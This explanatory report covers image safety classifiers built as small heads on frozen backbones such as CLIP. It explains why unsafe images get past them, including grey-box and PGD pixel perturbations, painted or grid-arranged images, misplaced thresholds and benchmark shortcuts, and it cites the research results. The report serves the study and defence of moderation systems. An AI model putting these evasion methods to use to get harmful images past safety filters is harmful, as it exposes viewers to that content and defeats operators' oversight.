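# Can adversarial or unfamiliar images bypass a frozen-backbone image safety classifier?

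## What is a frozen-backbone safety head, and what counts as a bypass?

An image safety classifier estimates whether a picture shows something its operator wants to keep out, such as pornography, gore or self-harm. Websites run these classifiers on uploads, researchers run them on training images, and companies use them to check the inputs or outputs of systems that read or generate images. Training a classifier from scratch takes a great many labelled pictures, so developers often pass each picture through a large vision model that somebody else has already trained, and train only a small classifier on its output.

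The backbone is the part of the classifier that the developers borrow. It turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the picture in all later steps. The developers train the safety head themselves. This head, often a single linear layer, turns the embedding into a safe or unsafe score. The backbone is frozen if its weights stay fixed throughout that training. An operator uses the classifier as a gate if its verdict alone decides which pictures pass.

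### From pixels to a verdict

Take one photograph, x. A common backbone is CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of the model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to place pictures and their captions close together. It accepts 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all, and returns an embedding φ(x) of 768. A linear safety head has one weight for each of the 768, collected in the list w, plus a constant b. It multiplies, adds up, and arrives at a score:

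s(x) = w·φ(x) + b

Most systems then convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and flag the picture if the result reaches a threshold. For example, suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 768, and training had produced w = (4, −1) and b = −1. A photograph with the embedding (0.80, 0.60) scores 3.2 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.6. The sigmoid turns that into 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system blocks the picture. *SSAFE* (2026) uses the same formula and threshold on a frozen backbone, but it detects AI-generated pictures rather than unsafe ones.

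The embeddings with s(x) = 0 form a flat boundary. The weights w set its orientation and b sets its position, so training a linear head means placing this boundary. Some heads have an extra layer or two, which lets the boundary curve. In both cases the head receives only the embedding, so two images with the same embedding get the same score, however different they look to a person.

### Why developers freeze the backbone

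Freezing the backbone makes the training problem much smaller, because a linear head on CLIP ViT-L/14 has 769 trainable numbers and the backbone has hundreds of millions. For a linear head with the usual loss function, the problem also becomes convex, so the search for the best weights can't get stuck on weights that are better than only the nearby alternatives. *SSAFE* gives this as a reason for its design, along with a lower risk of overfitting to the image generators in its training set.

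Labels are also scarce. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) found that well-chosen pairs of safe and unsafe images helped lightweight guards learn more from few training examples. A small team can collect that much data, but retraining a whole vision model on so few images would be risky.

Freezing the backbone can also save computation, because several tasks can share its output. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present a backbone from Meta that is meant to stay frozen, and argue that a single pass through it can serve many tasks, with large savings on phones and other small devices. NVIDIA's data-cleaning toolkit NeMo Curator already shares embeddings in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's *Data Processing Concepts (Image)*, it computes CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings and uses them to score aesthetics, detect "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures and find duplicates.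 Once the embedding exists, another linear head takes 768 multiplications.

It is harder to tell how much time this saves compared with a complete guard model, which is trained or prompted as a whole to judge content. *SafeVision* (2025) reports that a guard model takes 0.313 seconds per image, while four small detectors for violence, nudity and weapons take between 0.033 and 0.123 seconds. The comparison is loose because one of the four is a YOLOv3 object detector with no frozen backbone, and *SafeVision* also claims speeds comparable to or better than those of every CLIP-based classifier in its binary tests.

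*InGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter that works inside a text-to-image generator, with three heads (pornography, gore and copyrighted characters) on one backbone. The paper considered freezing that backbone but retrained all of it on labelled examples, reasoning that its earlier training had adapted it to the generator's internal data without giving it features specific to safety. The same concern applies to any general-purpose backbone, such as CLIP, which was not trained to judge whether a knife in an image is a kitchen tool or a threat.

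### Two meanings of "shared"

People call a backbone shared in two different situations, and the risks differ.

Many classifiers use copies of the same public model. CLIP ViT-L/14 is the backbone of the NSFW detector in NeMo Curator and of an aesthetics predictor that NVIDIA describes as a plain linear classifier. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* also lists it as the parent model of the filter that accompanies the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because anyone can download CLIP ViT-L/14, an attacker who has never seen a particular company's head can still study how the backbone computes the features that the head classifies. What the attacker learns may carry over to other filters on the same backbone.

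In the other, the head uses the internal features of the model it protects. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did this for text by training a small head on a chatbot's last layer to give each new token (a word or piece of a word) a safety score. The head took 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 48 for the chatbot to produce the token, and had about 1.1% as many parameters as LlamaGuard, a separate guard model. The experiment didn't involve images, but a head on a vision-language model could work the same way. The drawback is that the head isn't independent of the model, so an input that distorts the model's internal representation also distorts what the head receives. An attacker would have to fool a separate guard separately. This follows from the design, but the size of the effect in practice has to be measured.

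The vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 processes images with a CLIP encoder, so a CLIP-based filter placed in front of it may fail on many of the same images, even though the filter is nominally a separate program.

### A pure case and a mixed one

The NSFW detector from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, is one of the clearest examples of a frozen-backbone safety head. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes a lightweight two-class model that takes a CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding of 768 numbers, rather than an image, and returns a value between 0 and 1. OpenAI's backbone stays unchanged. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* describes the head as a multilayer perceptron, a small network of stacked layers, which makes it slightly more complex than a single linear layer. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann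 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the head was trained on 240,000 samples. Schuhmann notes that people had manually checked the test labels but not all of the training labels.

SafeAtlas Guard is a mixed case because its backbone is trained for safety classification before it is frozen. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start with Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, in versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first update all its weights, in one pass through 1.5 million training instances, to teach it to write out a safety level and a harm category for an image, a user's request about an image, or an assistant's reply. They then freeze the backbone and train several small heads on its internal features.

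The main head rates each item on five ordered levels, from "safe core" through "boundary uncertain" to "unsafe core". It reduces the features to one risk value and compares that value with four learned cut-points to get the probabilities that the item lies above levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. The expected level μ is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, and the published score is 100 × (μ − 1)/4. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give a μ of 2.9 and a score of 47.5. Another head picks one of 15 harm categories or "none", and three more imitate the verdicts of other guard models on requests and replies.

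So SafeAtlas Guard's backbone is frozen only in the second stage. If a CLIP embedding contains information about nudity, it is because that information helped match pictures with captions. SafeAtlas Guard's developers deliberately put safety information into the features, which makes classification easier for the small heads. Evidence about one design therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

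Both differ from guard models trained end to end, where training adjusts the layers that compute the features as well as those that give the verdict. Wang and colleagues list LLaVAGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4 among existing guards. These are complete models, usually with billions of parameters, and some judge images against a written policy that the operator can change. End-to-end training doesn't guarantee coverage, though. Wang and colleagues tested a range of guards on two outside image-only benchmarks using F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flagged items that were unsafe. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0% on both and Llama Guard 4 scored 26.4% and 18.3%, compared with 68.4% and 71.7% for the largest SafeAtlas Guard. Meta built both Llama Guards to moderate conversations, which may explain part of the gap, and the figures come from a competing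 team.

### Why an unsafe picture gets through

A bypass is an unsafe image that the classifier passes and that is still harmful to the person who sees it. An unsafe photograph painted completely black would pass, but it wouldn't count as a bypass because it could no longer harm a viewer. An image can be a bypass whether or not anyone altered it to get past the classifier. The fix, however, depends on which kind of failure let the image through.

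The backbone may not represent the feature that makes an image unsafe. Helbling and colleagues tested something close to this. They used an image-editing model to remove only the offending detail, such as an insulting gesture, from unsafe pictures. After checking the results by machine and by hand, they had 1,510 pairs of nearly identical pictures, one safe and one unsafe. They then compared each pair's embeddings in LLaVA 1.5's CLIP encoder using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The paired embeddings were more similar than those of the closest safe and unsafe pictures in an ordinary dataset, and the more similar they were, the more often LLaVA 1.5 misjudged the pair. By far the most common mistake among the models they tested as guards was to call both pictures safe.

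With a linear head, the scores of two pictures differ by w·(φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)), which can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the embeddings. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart. The toy weights above have a length of about 4.1, so the scores could differ by at most 0.82, and in most directions by far less. High similarity doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a head with larger weights could pick up a small but consistent difference, though it would be somewhat less robust. LLaVA 1.5 is also a full model given a prompt, not a safety head, so it is relevant to safety heads only because of its encoder.

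A miss can also occur when the embedding contains the feature but the head never learned to use it. To test for this, retrain the head on the same frozen backbone with examples of the missed kind. If the misses disappear, the backbone was not the cause. In the *SafeVision* comparison, a violence detector reached an accuracy of 0.843 on one test set and 0.000 on two others. *SafeVision* attributes such zeros to harm types absent from a detector's training. Not all of the detectors it compares are heads on frozen backbones, but a head trained without examples of a harm is no better equipped to flag it.

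A third possibility is that the backbone represents the feature in the original picture and the head uses it correctly, but a change to the picture moves the embedding φ(x) across the boundary to the safe side. In the toy example, a shift from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.28, 0.96) takes the score from 1.6 to −0.84 and the sigmoid output from 0.83 to 0.30. Croce and colleagues produce such shifts with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes found by optimisation. They look for a change δ that brings the embedding of an unsafe picture as close as possible to the embeddings of 16 safe ones. The quantity they minimise depends on φ but not on w or b, and minimising it was enough to get most unsafe test pictures past the LAION detector. Writing placed in the picture can also move an embedding, without any optimisation.

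A badly set threshold is a separate fault, because the backbone and head may both be working well. When LAION (2024) cleaned and re-released its dataset of 5.8 billion image links, it applied two thresholds to the same detector score. One edition drops samples that score above 0.95 if a keyword filter also flags the text, which removed 65 million. A stricter edition drops everything above 0.45, which removed 176 million. An image that scores 0.7 therefore stays in the first edition but not the second, even though the head is the same. LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the known child abuse material it had matched scored above 0.99. However, its log mentions 92 detected samples below 0.95, for which it had file fingerprints to match against instead. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to guarantee protection from such material.

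The right threshold also depends on the data. The Hugging Face model card for *SafeAtlas-Guard-4B* uses cut-offs on a 0–100 score that range from 15 on some benchmarks to 75 on another, and NVIDIA advises users of the LAION detector to calibrate the threshold themselves using a sample of scores. Testing a classifier at every threshold can show whether a poorly chosen one explains its errors. Helbling and colleagues did this for several open models and found that their edited pictures were generally harder to classify than ordinary ones at every threshold, so the choice of threshold did not explain the difference.

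### What the attacker knows, and how much may change

Claims about deliberate attacks are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had to work with. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole classifier, including the backbone, the head's weights and the threshold, and can compute directly which pixel changes lower the score. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only the backbone. Croce and colleagues use this type of attack, which they consider realistic because companies build on public models and keep the rest private. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit a picture, see the verdict or score, adjust the picture and try again.

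The grey-box case understates an attacker's access to the LAION detector and SafeAtlas Guard, because their developers have also published the heads. It better fits the many operators who train a private head on a public backbone.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence under test. For example, a defence might blur each image before classification. An older attack may fail only because it wasn't designed for the blur, whereas an adaptive attacker includes the blur in the optimisation. There is little evidence that a defence works unless it withstands an adaptive attack.

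Attack experiments also limit how much each pixel value may change. This limit, called the pixel budget, is nearly always given as a fraction such as 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255 the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A mid-grey value of 128 could end up anywhere from 120 to 136. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where the subscript ∞ means that the limit applies to the largest single change. All 150,528 values may change at once, but the result usually looks like the original, perhaps with faint noise. The budget is a convention that makes experiments comparable, and a real attacker can ignore it as long as the image is still harmful.

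### Counting the misses

The measures used to judge a safety head are easiest to see on a small example. The counts here are invented.

| Test images | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 unsafe, unaltered | 180 | 20 |
| 800 safe, unaltered | 40 | 760 |
| The same 200 unsafe, after an attack | 60 | 140 |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe images that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

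When unsafe pictures are rare, a 5% false-positive rate means that most flagged pictures are harmless. If 1,000 of a million uploads are unsafe, this classifier would catch 900 of them and also flag 49,950 harmless pictures. Someone has to review those, or the site will annoy users by wrongly blocking their pictures. Sites are often tempted to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but also lowers recall.

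AUROC measures how well the scores rank unsafe images above safe ones, independently of any threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe image scores higher than a random safe one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. It can't be calculated from the table, which records only decisions. For example, if three unsafe images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. Despite this fairly good ranking, a threshold of 0.95 would catch none of the unsafe images. High AUROC with low recall is the typical sign of a misplaced threshold.

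Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. For the unsafe images in the table, it is 60 of 200, or 30%, down from 90% without the attack. Researchers sometimes attack both classes and sometimes only one, and the choice of images to include in the average can change the result considerably. If the 800 safe images are left unaltered and included, robust accuracy in the same experiment is 82% (820 of 1,000), even though the classifier labels 140 of the 200 unsafe images as safe.

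## How does the head do on images unlike its training data?

A safety head learns its decision boundary from one set of labelled images but has to classify images from elsewhere. A systematic difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and it can let unsafe images through even when nobody has tried to fool the classifier. The new images may differ in style or source, be degraded by blur or compression, or show a harm that the training labels never covered. The operator may also have changed the content rules.

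A classifier can miss an image unlike its training data because of the backbone, the head or the threshold, and most tests record only that a score fell. Experiments that keep the backbone fixed and change the head are more informative. If a different head does well on the same embeddings, the embeddings contained the necessary information.

### Photographs and generated pictures

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight classifiers on photographs and AI-generated pictures, and later studies still use its images. The researchers used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of them labelled each picture and a third settled disagreements. After discarding pictures that nobody could judge, they had 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. They sorted these into 11 categories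 from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The labellers agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity), so some of the errors below are disputes about what counts as unsafe.

Five of the eight are what Qu and colleagues call conventional classifiers, and four of those (the LAION detector, MultiHeaded, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter) use CLIP as the backbone. MultiHeaded has five linear heads, trained on 800 generated pictures. Q16 compares a picture's embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. Stable Diffusion's filter measures how close the embedding is to 20 sensitive concepts. The fifth conventional classifier, NudeNet, is a smaller network trained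 in full on about 160,000 pictures. The remaining three are general vision-language models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V) prompted for a safety verdict.

Sexual content is the category that most of them cover, so it gives the clearest comparison. The figures are F1 scores.

| Classifier | Safety training images | Photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
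| LAION detector | photographs | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | photographs | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | none specific | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | none specific | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | none specific | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The LAION detector and MultiHeaded both classify CLIP embeddings, but the LAION detector scores about ten points lower on generated pictures, while MultiHeaded scores twelve points higher. The obvious difference is that MultiHeaded's head was trained on generated pictures. Its score of 0.815 suggests that CLIP represents nudity in those pictures well enough for a head to detect it, so the LAION detector's loss looks more like a fault of the head than of the backbone. The comparison is imperfect because the two collections contain different pictures, and LLaVA, which had no such training, also did much better on the generated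 ones.

Qu and colleagues noticed that the missed pictures included many paintings and many grids of four or nine small images. To test both features, they took photographs that NudeNet, the LAION detector or Q16 had flagged correctly and used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths. They also rearranged each photograph as grids of two by two, three by three and four by four. They removed the originals whose content had changed in the process, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. The three classifiers generally got worse as the painting style grew stronger and the grid finer.

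The sample has only seventeen originals, but it varies style while keeping content the same, which is rare in this literature. The comparison still doesn't identify the cause of the misses. Each small picture in a four-by-four grid gets only 56 by 56 of CLIP's 224 by 224 pixels, so the harmful detail may be lost before the head receives its input. Or the detail may survive, but the head was never trained on embeddings of grids. Qu and colleagues count a painted nude as unsafe if a photographed one would be, but an operator who exempts art wouldn't count those pictures as misses.

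### A head that did best at home

Qu and colleagues also trained their own heads, which provides the most direct evidence here about frozen-backbone classifiers. They put 11 small networks, one per category, on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings and trained them on 80% of the UnsafeBench images. On the remaining 20%, the heads reached an F1 of 0.859, the highest of the four methods compared, ahead of a fine-tuned LLaVA (0.844) and GPT-4V (0.717).

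The order reversed on five outside collections. The heads had the lowest average F1 of the four, 0.752, while the fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.836 and GPT-4V 0.830. The heads did well on pornography (0.954), worse on self-harm (0.801) and violent behaviour (0.740), and badly on a set of photographs that people had rated for morality (0.365). The collections for pornography, self-harm and violence appear to contain only unsafe pictures. If so, every flag is correct and F1 can be converted to recall, which gives about 67% of the self-harm pictures caught and 59% of the violent ones.

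One reason may be the size of the heads. Each had two layers and about 296,000 parameters, but there were only about 8,100 training images. A head that large can fit peculiarities of its training set. A linear head on the same embedding has 769 parameters and is less able to do so, though Qu and colleagues didn't test one.

The fourth method supports this explanation. It used the same CLIP model and training pictures, but instead of fitting a network, it adjusted eight vectors in each of two text prompts and checked which prompt was closer to the picture's embedding. It scored only 0.687 on UnsafeBench but 0.802 on the outside collections, including 0.971 on self-harm and 0.931 on violence. If those gains are real, the frozen embedding contained the information and the larger heads failed to use it. However, a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on a collection with no safe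 pictures, and this method's low UnsafeBench score may mean that it flags too much. Testing it on safe pictures from the same outside sources would have shown whether it does.

### What the UnsafeBench attack test measured

Qu and colleagues also tested the seven open classifiers with small pixel changes. They let each colour value move by up to 0.01 of its range, about 2.5 of the 255 steps, and used only pictures that the classifier had judged correctly. Average robust accuracy was between 0.29 and 0.51 for the conventional classifiers and between 0.56 and 0.73 for LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

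The lower range overstates the conventional classifiers' robustness because each average covers four tests, one of which is random noise. No attacker would choose random noise, and it left robust accuracy at 0.999 or 1.000. The LAION detector's average of 0.507 on photographs combines 0.999 under noise with its results under three white-box attacks: 0.603 under a quick single-step attack, 0.423 under an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, and 0.001 under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes up to 100 small steps. Without the noise, the average is 0.342. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and under PGD none of the conventional classifiers kept robust accuracy above 0.003.

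The same test shows that distribution shift can make classifiers easier to attack. Under the single-step attack, the LAION detector's robust accuracy was 0.603 on photographs and 0.451 on generated pictures, and the other conventional classifiers also did worse on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be less confident about generated pictures, even when they classified them correctly. Those pictures lie closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the classification.

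### Benchmarks that give the answer away

A head can score well on a test set without having learned to recognise harm. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They used linear probes, which are linear heads trained on a model's internal features, with two frozen vision-language models as backbones, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B.

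The study's scores are for judging pairs of an image and a request, not images alone. For example, asking how to serve the food in a photograph is harmless if the food is fresh and dangerous if it has spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless either way. But the probe that Zhang and colleagues used for screening receives only the features of the image. Both models process the image before the request, and each position can draw only on earlier positions, so the request can't affect those features. Swapping one request for another didn't change them at all. The probe's construction is therefore very close to that of an image safety head.

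Zhang and colleagues tested whether five public benchmarks require both the image and the request. They trained a linear classifier on coarse colour statistics, without a vision model. It separated the safe and unsafe items of MMSafeAware perfectly (AUROC 1.0000), and reached 0.9890 on VLGuard and 0.8947 on part of MOSSBench. It reached only 0.59 on both VSCBench and MSSBench, but image-only probes still reached 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen pictures from those two benchmarks. The wording of the request can also be enough to predict the label. When they paired each of 198 pictures with one harmless and one harmful request, a probe given a blank grey canvas instead of the picture reached 0.9645.

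A head trained on VLGuard could therefore classify nearly every test image correctly by relying on colour and lighting. Those cues are useless on images from another source, and the original test score would not show the problem.

Repeated photographs also inflate scores. MSSBench pairs each photograph with several requests and gives it the same label every time. If researchers split the benchmark by request, 58.5% of its records share a photograph with the training set. Zhang and colleagues showed how serious this is by predicting the held-out labels from image file size with perfect accuracy. They then compared this split with an image-disjoint one, in which no test photograph appears in training, and set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate.

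| Probe and benchmark | Recall, split by request | Recall, image-disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, MSSBench | 88.0% | 29.9% |
| SmolVLM2, MSSBench | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, VSCBench | 51.6% | 41.3% |
| SmolVLM2, VSCBench | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Only about 2% of VSCBench's records have pictures that repeat across the split, and its recall changes much less. On MSSBench the two probes had been memorising photographs. Most of the loss doesn't show up in AUROC, which for Qwen3-VL falls only from 0.98 to 0.90 while recall falls by 58 points. A gate has to work at a low false-positive rate, where an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't guarantee much recall.

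### Why a new threshold can't repair a bad ranking

Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on one benchmark and tested it on the other. With the old threshold, probes trained on MSSBench flagged between 55% and 80% of the safe items in VSCBench, while those trained on VSCBench flagged between 2% and 14% of the safe items in MSSBench. So the scores had shifted, and resetting the threshold on safe items from the new benchmark brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% every time. That figure is optimistic because they used the same items to set the threshold and to check it.

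Recall stayed poor, at between 6.4% and 14.4% when averaged over four depths in each model. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, reached only 14.8%. AUROC had fallen to between 0.48 and 0.67.

For example, suppose three unsafe pictures score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and three safe ones score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The unsafe picture scores higher in five of the nine unsafe-safe pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. A threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 flags none of the safe pictures but catches only one unsafe one. Catching all three requires lowering the threshold to 0.2, which also flags two of the three safe pictures. Thresholds in between trade one error for the other. Moving the threshold doesn't change how the pictures are ranked.

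Recalibration can fix a fault that leaves the order of the scores intact. If a new camera had raised every score by 0.2, for example, raising the threshold by 0.2 would restore every decision. But as AUROC approaches 0.5, safe and unsafe scores tend to overlap almost completely, so a threshold that flags 5% of the safe images will catch little more than 5% of the unsafe ones.

The cause is mostly the head. Probes trained on the target benchmark, using the same frozen features, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on held-out images. The features therefore contained a usable signal, but the weights learned on the other benchmark pointed in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues provide further support with groups of four items in which only the combination of a dangerous scene and a request to act was unsafe. A rule based on the image alone or the text alone can rank that item first in at most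 half of the groups. Linear probes with access to both ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL and 93.0% for SmolVLM2.

The practical remedy is to retrain the head on labelled examples from the new source, including unsafe ones. Giving the model a written safety rubric didn't avoid the problem. Probes trained on the resulting features also fell to between 6.5% and 30.8% recall when Zhang and colleagues moved them to another benchmark.

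### Harms missing from the labels

The LAION detector has no class for self-harm or terrorist symbols, so a low score doesn't indicate whether an image contains either. Operators nevertheless use narrow detectors as general filters. According to Qu and colleagues, researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet for this purpose. The pair's F1 was 0.665 on the categories it covers.

A classifier can also miss content in categories it is meant to cover. In UnsafeBench, the average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful pictures and GPT-4V missed 14%, though GPT-4V also wrongly flagged 43% of the safe pictures in that category. Q16 and GPT-4V missed 58 of the same hateful pictures, including swastika tattoos and a well-known antisemitic caricature. Such symbols can be small, and recognising them takes specific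 knowledge. The test doesn't show whether CLIP's features left out the symbols or Q16 never learned what they meant.

Guard models have improved since then, but unevenly. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, tested various guards on images without text. Some of its F1 scores follow.

| Model | UnsafeBench | Pornography | Hateful memes | Weapons | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.432 | 0.828 | 0.650 | 0.0025 | 0.188 |
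| Llama Guard 4 | 0.485 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.672 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.543 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.852 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.800 | 0.919 | 0.850 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025 on weapons, which means that it caught about one weapon picture in 800 if none of its flags were false alarms. It scored 0.828 on pornography, so a general failure of vision doesn't explain the result. In the conversations that Meta built it to moderate, a gun in a photograph may break no rule until somebody asks for something harmful. *SingGuard* similarly concludes that training on image-text conversations is no substitute for a balanced set of images. A safety head would have an equivalent fault if its training labels left out a category.

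The SingGuard figures come from the developer of the winning model, which was also trained on UnsafeBench pictures, though the team says it kept the test portions of such datasets separate. SingGuard and another guard, LLaVAShield, both scored 1.000 on violence, so that test no longer distinguishes the best models. None of the models in the table is a small head on a frozen general backbone. A guard with billions of trained parameters can still miss almost everything in one category, and a much smaller head has no obvious protection against the same fault.

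### Does the frozen encoder set a limit?

Most of the evidence so far has implicated the head, but *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) raises the possibility that the frozen vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes images, limits guards' performance. Na built ResponseGuard, which pools a request, a reply and an optional image into one representation and classifies it with a small head. Training adapts the language part of the model but leaves the vision encoder frozen. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, which was trained on the same data but writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

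ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL scored within about a point of each other on judging text requests. On the two image-only tests, ResponseGuard scored lower, with F1 scores of 65.5 and 82.4 out of 100 against GuardReasoner-VL's 70.9 and 86.5. Na suggests that the gap may come from ResponseGuard's frozen encoders rather than its lack of reasoning, and reports that GuardReasoner-VL directs almost none of its attention to the image when classifying.

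Both guards use frozen encoders, so freezing alone can't explain why one does better than the other. It could limit both guards' scores, but on the second image test both scored higher than their text averages, which are about 78. The encoder may well limit fine distinctions, and better evidence for this is Helbling and colleagues' finding that safe and unsafe versions of one picture had nearly identical CLIP embeddings. An experiment that unfroze the encoder and kept everything else the same would test Na's suggestion directly.

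### Blur, compression and other wear

Pictures lose quality as people save, resize and forward them. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much nine ordinary changes, including JPEG compression, brightness, noise and several kinds of blur, move the embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, a backbone that Meta trained on images without captions. For each picture, they applied one change at several strengths and found the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. A larger radius means the embedding moved more.

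The backbones differed in how much each change affected them. On everyday photographs, CLIP ViT-L/14 had an average radius of 0.084 under JPEG compression and 0.108 under defocus blur. A DINOv2 model of the same size was steadier under compression (0.038) but less steady under blur (0.146). CLIP ViT-L/14 was less steady than the smaller ViT-B/16 under every change, while the larger DINOv2 model was steadier than the smaller one.

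These radii limit how far a linear head's score can move. Two embeddings inside a ball of radius 0.084 are at most 0.168 apart. With the toy weights from the earlier example, whose length is about 4.1, the score can change by at most 0.69. A picture with a score of 1.6 would stay flagged, but one with a score of 0.4 might not. When the embedding moves by a typical amount, ordinary wear therefore mainly endangers pictures that were already close to the boundary. The radii are averages, though, and some pictures' embeddings move much further.

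Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on classification, using everyday objects (ImageNet) and dishes of food (Food101). They didn't test safety labels.

| Change | CLIP, no trained head, objects | DINOv2, linear head, objects | DINOv2, linear head, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 68.4% | 86.6% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 points | −2.0 | −2.9 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −7.1 |
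| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −9.1 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −6.8 |

The last two columns show results for a linear head on a frozen backbone, the same design as the safety classifier but used for a different task. Blur hurt food classification more than object classification, perhaps because dishes differ in texture, which blur removes. If so, blur could also hurt a head that detects small wounds or pills more than one that detects nudity, but this would need to be measured.

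The immediate cause of lower accuracy on degraded images is a shift in their embeddings. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius of this shift grew, so an operator can estimate the loss without labelling every degraded image. They also reduced the shift by retraining CLIP on 20,000 images to keep compressed copies close to their originals, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. This retraining requires unfreezing the backbone at least once.

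The only direct evidence on this question for safety classifiers comes from the random-noise images in the UnsafeBench attack test. The noise changed almost no verdicts, but it was too faint for the result to be strong evidence that a classifier would correctly judge a screenshot of a screenshot.

### When the rules change

The same picture can also become unsafe when the operator adopts a new policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark for this, SafeEditBench, in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. Like Helbling and colleagues, they edited unsafe pictures to remove only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 pairs of original and edited pictures under five policies. L1, the most permissive, allows everything in the set. L5, the strictest, forbids even an embrace and classes 59% of the pictures as unsafe. L3 and L4 are closest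 to common expectations.

Piao and colleagues tested guard models that receive the policy as text and so could in principle adapt to it, but most barely did. QwenGuard-7B had an F1 of 66 under L4 but 33 under L3 and 14 under L2. LlavaGuard-7B scored 66, 32 and 17. Under L1, which is measured by accuracy, QwenGuard-7B judged only 16% of the pictures correctly, meaning it kept flagging pictures that the policy now explicitly allowed. In one case it flagged firearms in a museum although the policy permitted educational displays.

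Some of these F1 scores partly reflect how many pictures are unsafe. F1 tends to be low when few are, and even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no safety training, scored only 21 under L2. Under the strict L5 policy, 59% of pictures are unsafe, so a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of about 74, higher than any model in the main comparison. A score of 65 under L5 is therefore no evidence that a guard has followed the policy.

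Training on one policy made models worse at applying others. Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labels from policy L4, and its F1 rose from 71 to 74 under L4 but fell from 70 to 58 under L5. Training on L1, which has only safe labels, produced a model that called every picture safe. The pattern also appears between benchmarks. QwenGuard-7B scored 85 on the benchmark paired with its training data and 44 on UnsafeBench, which has different categories and labellers.

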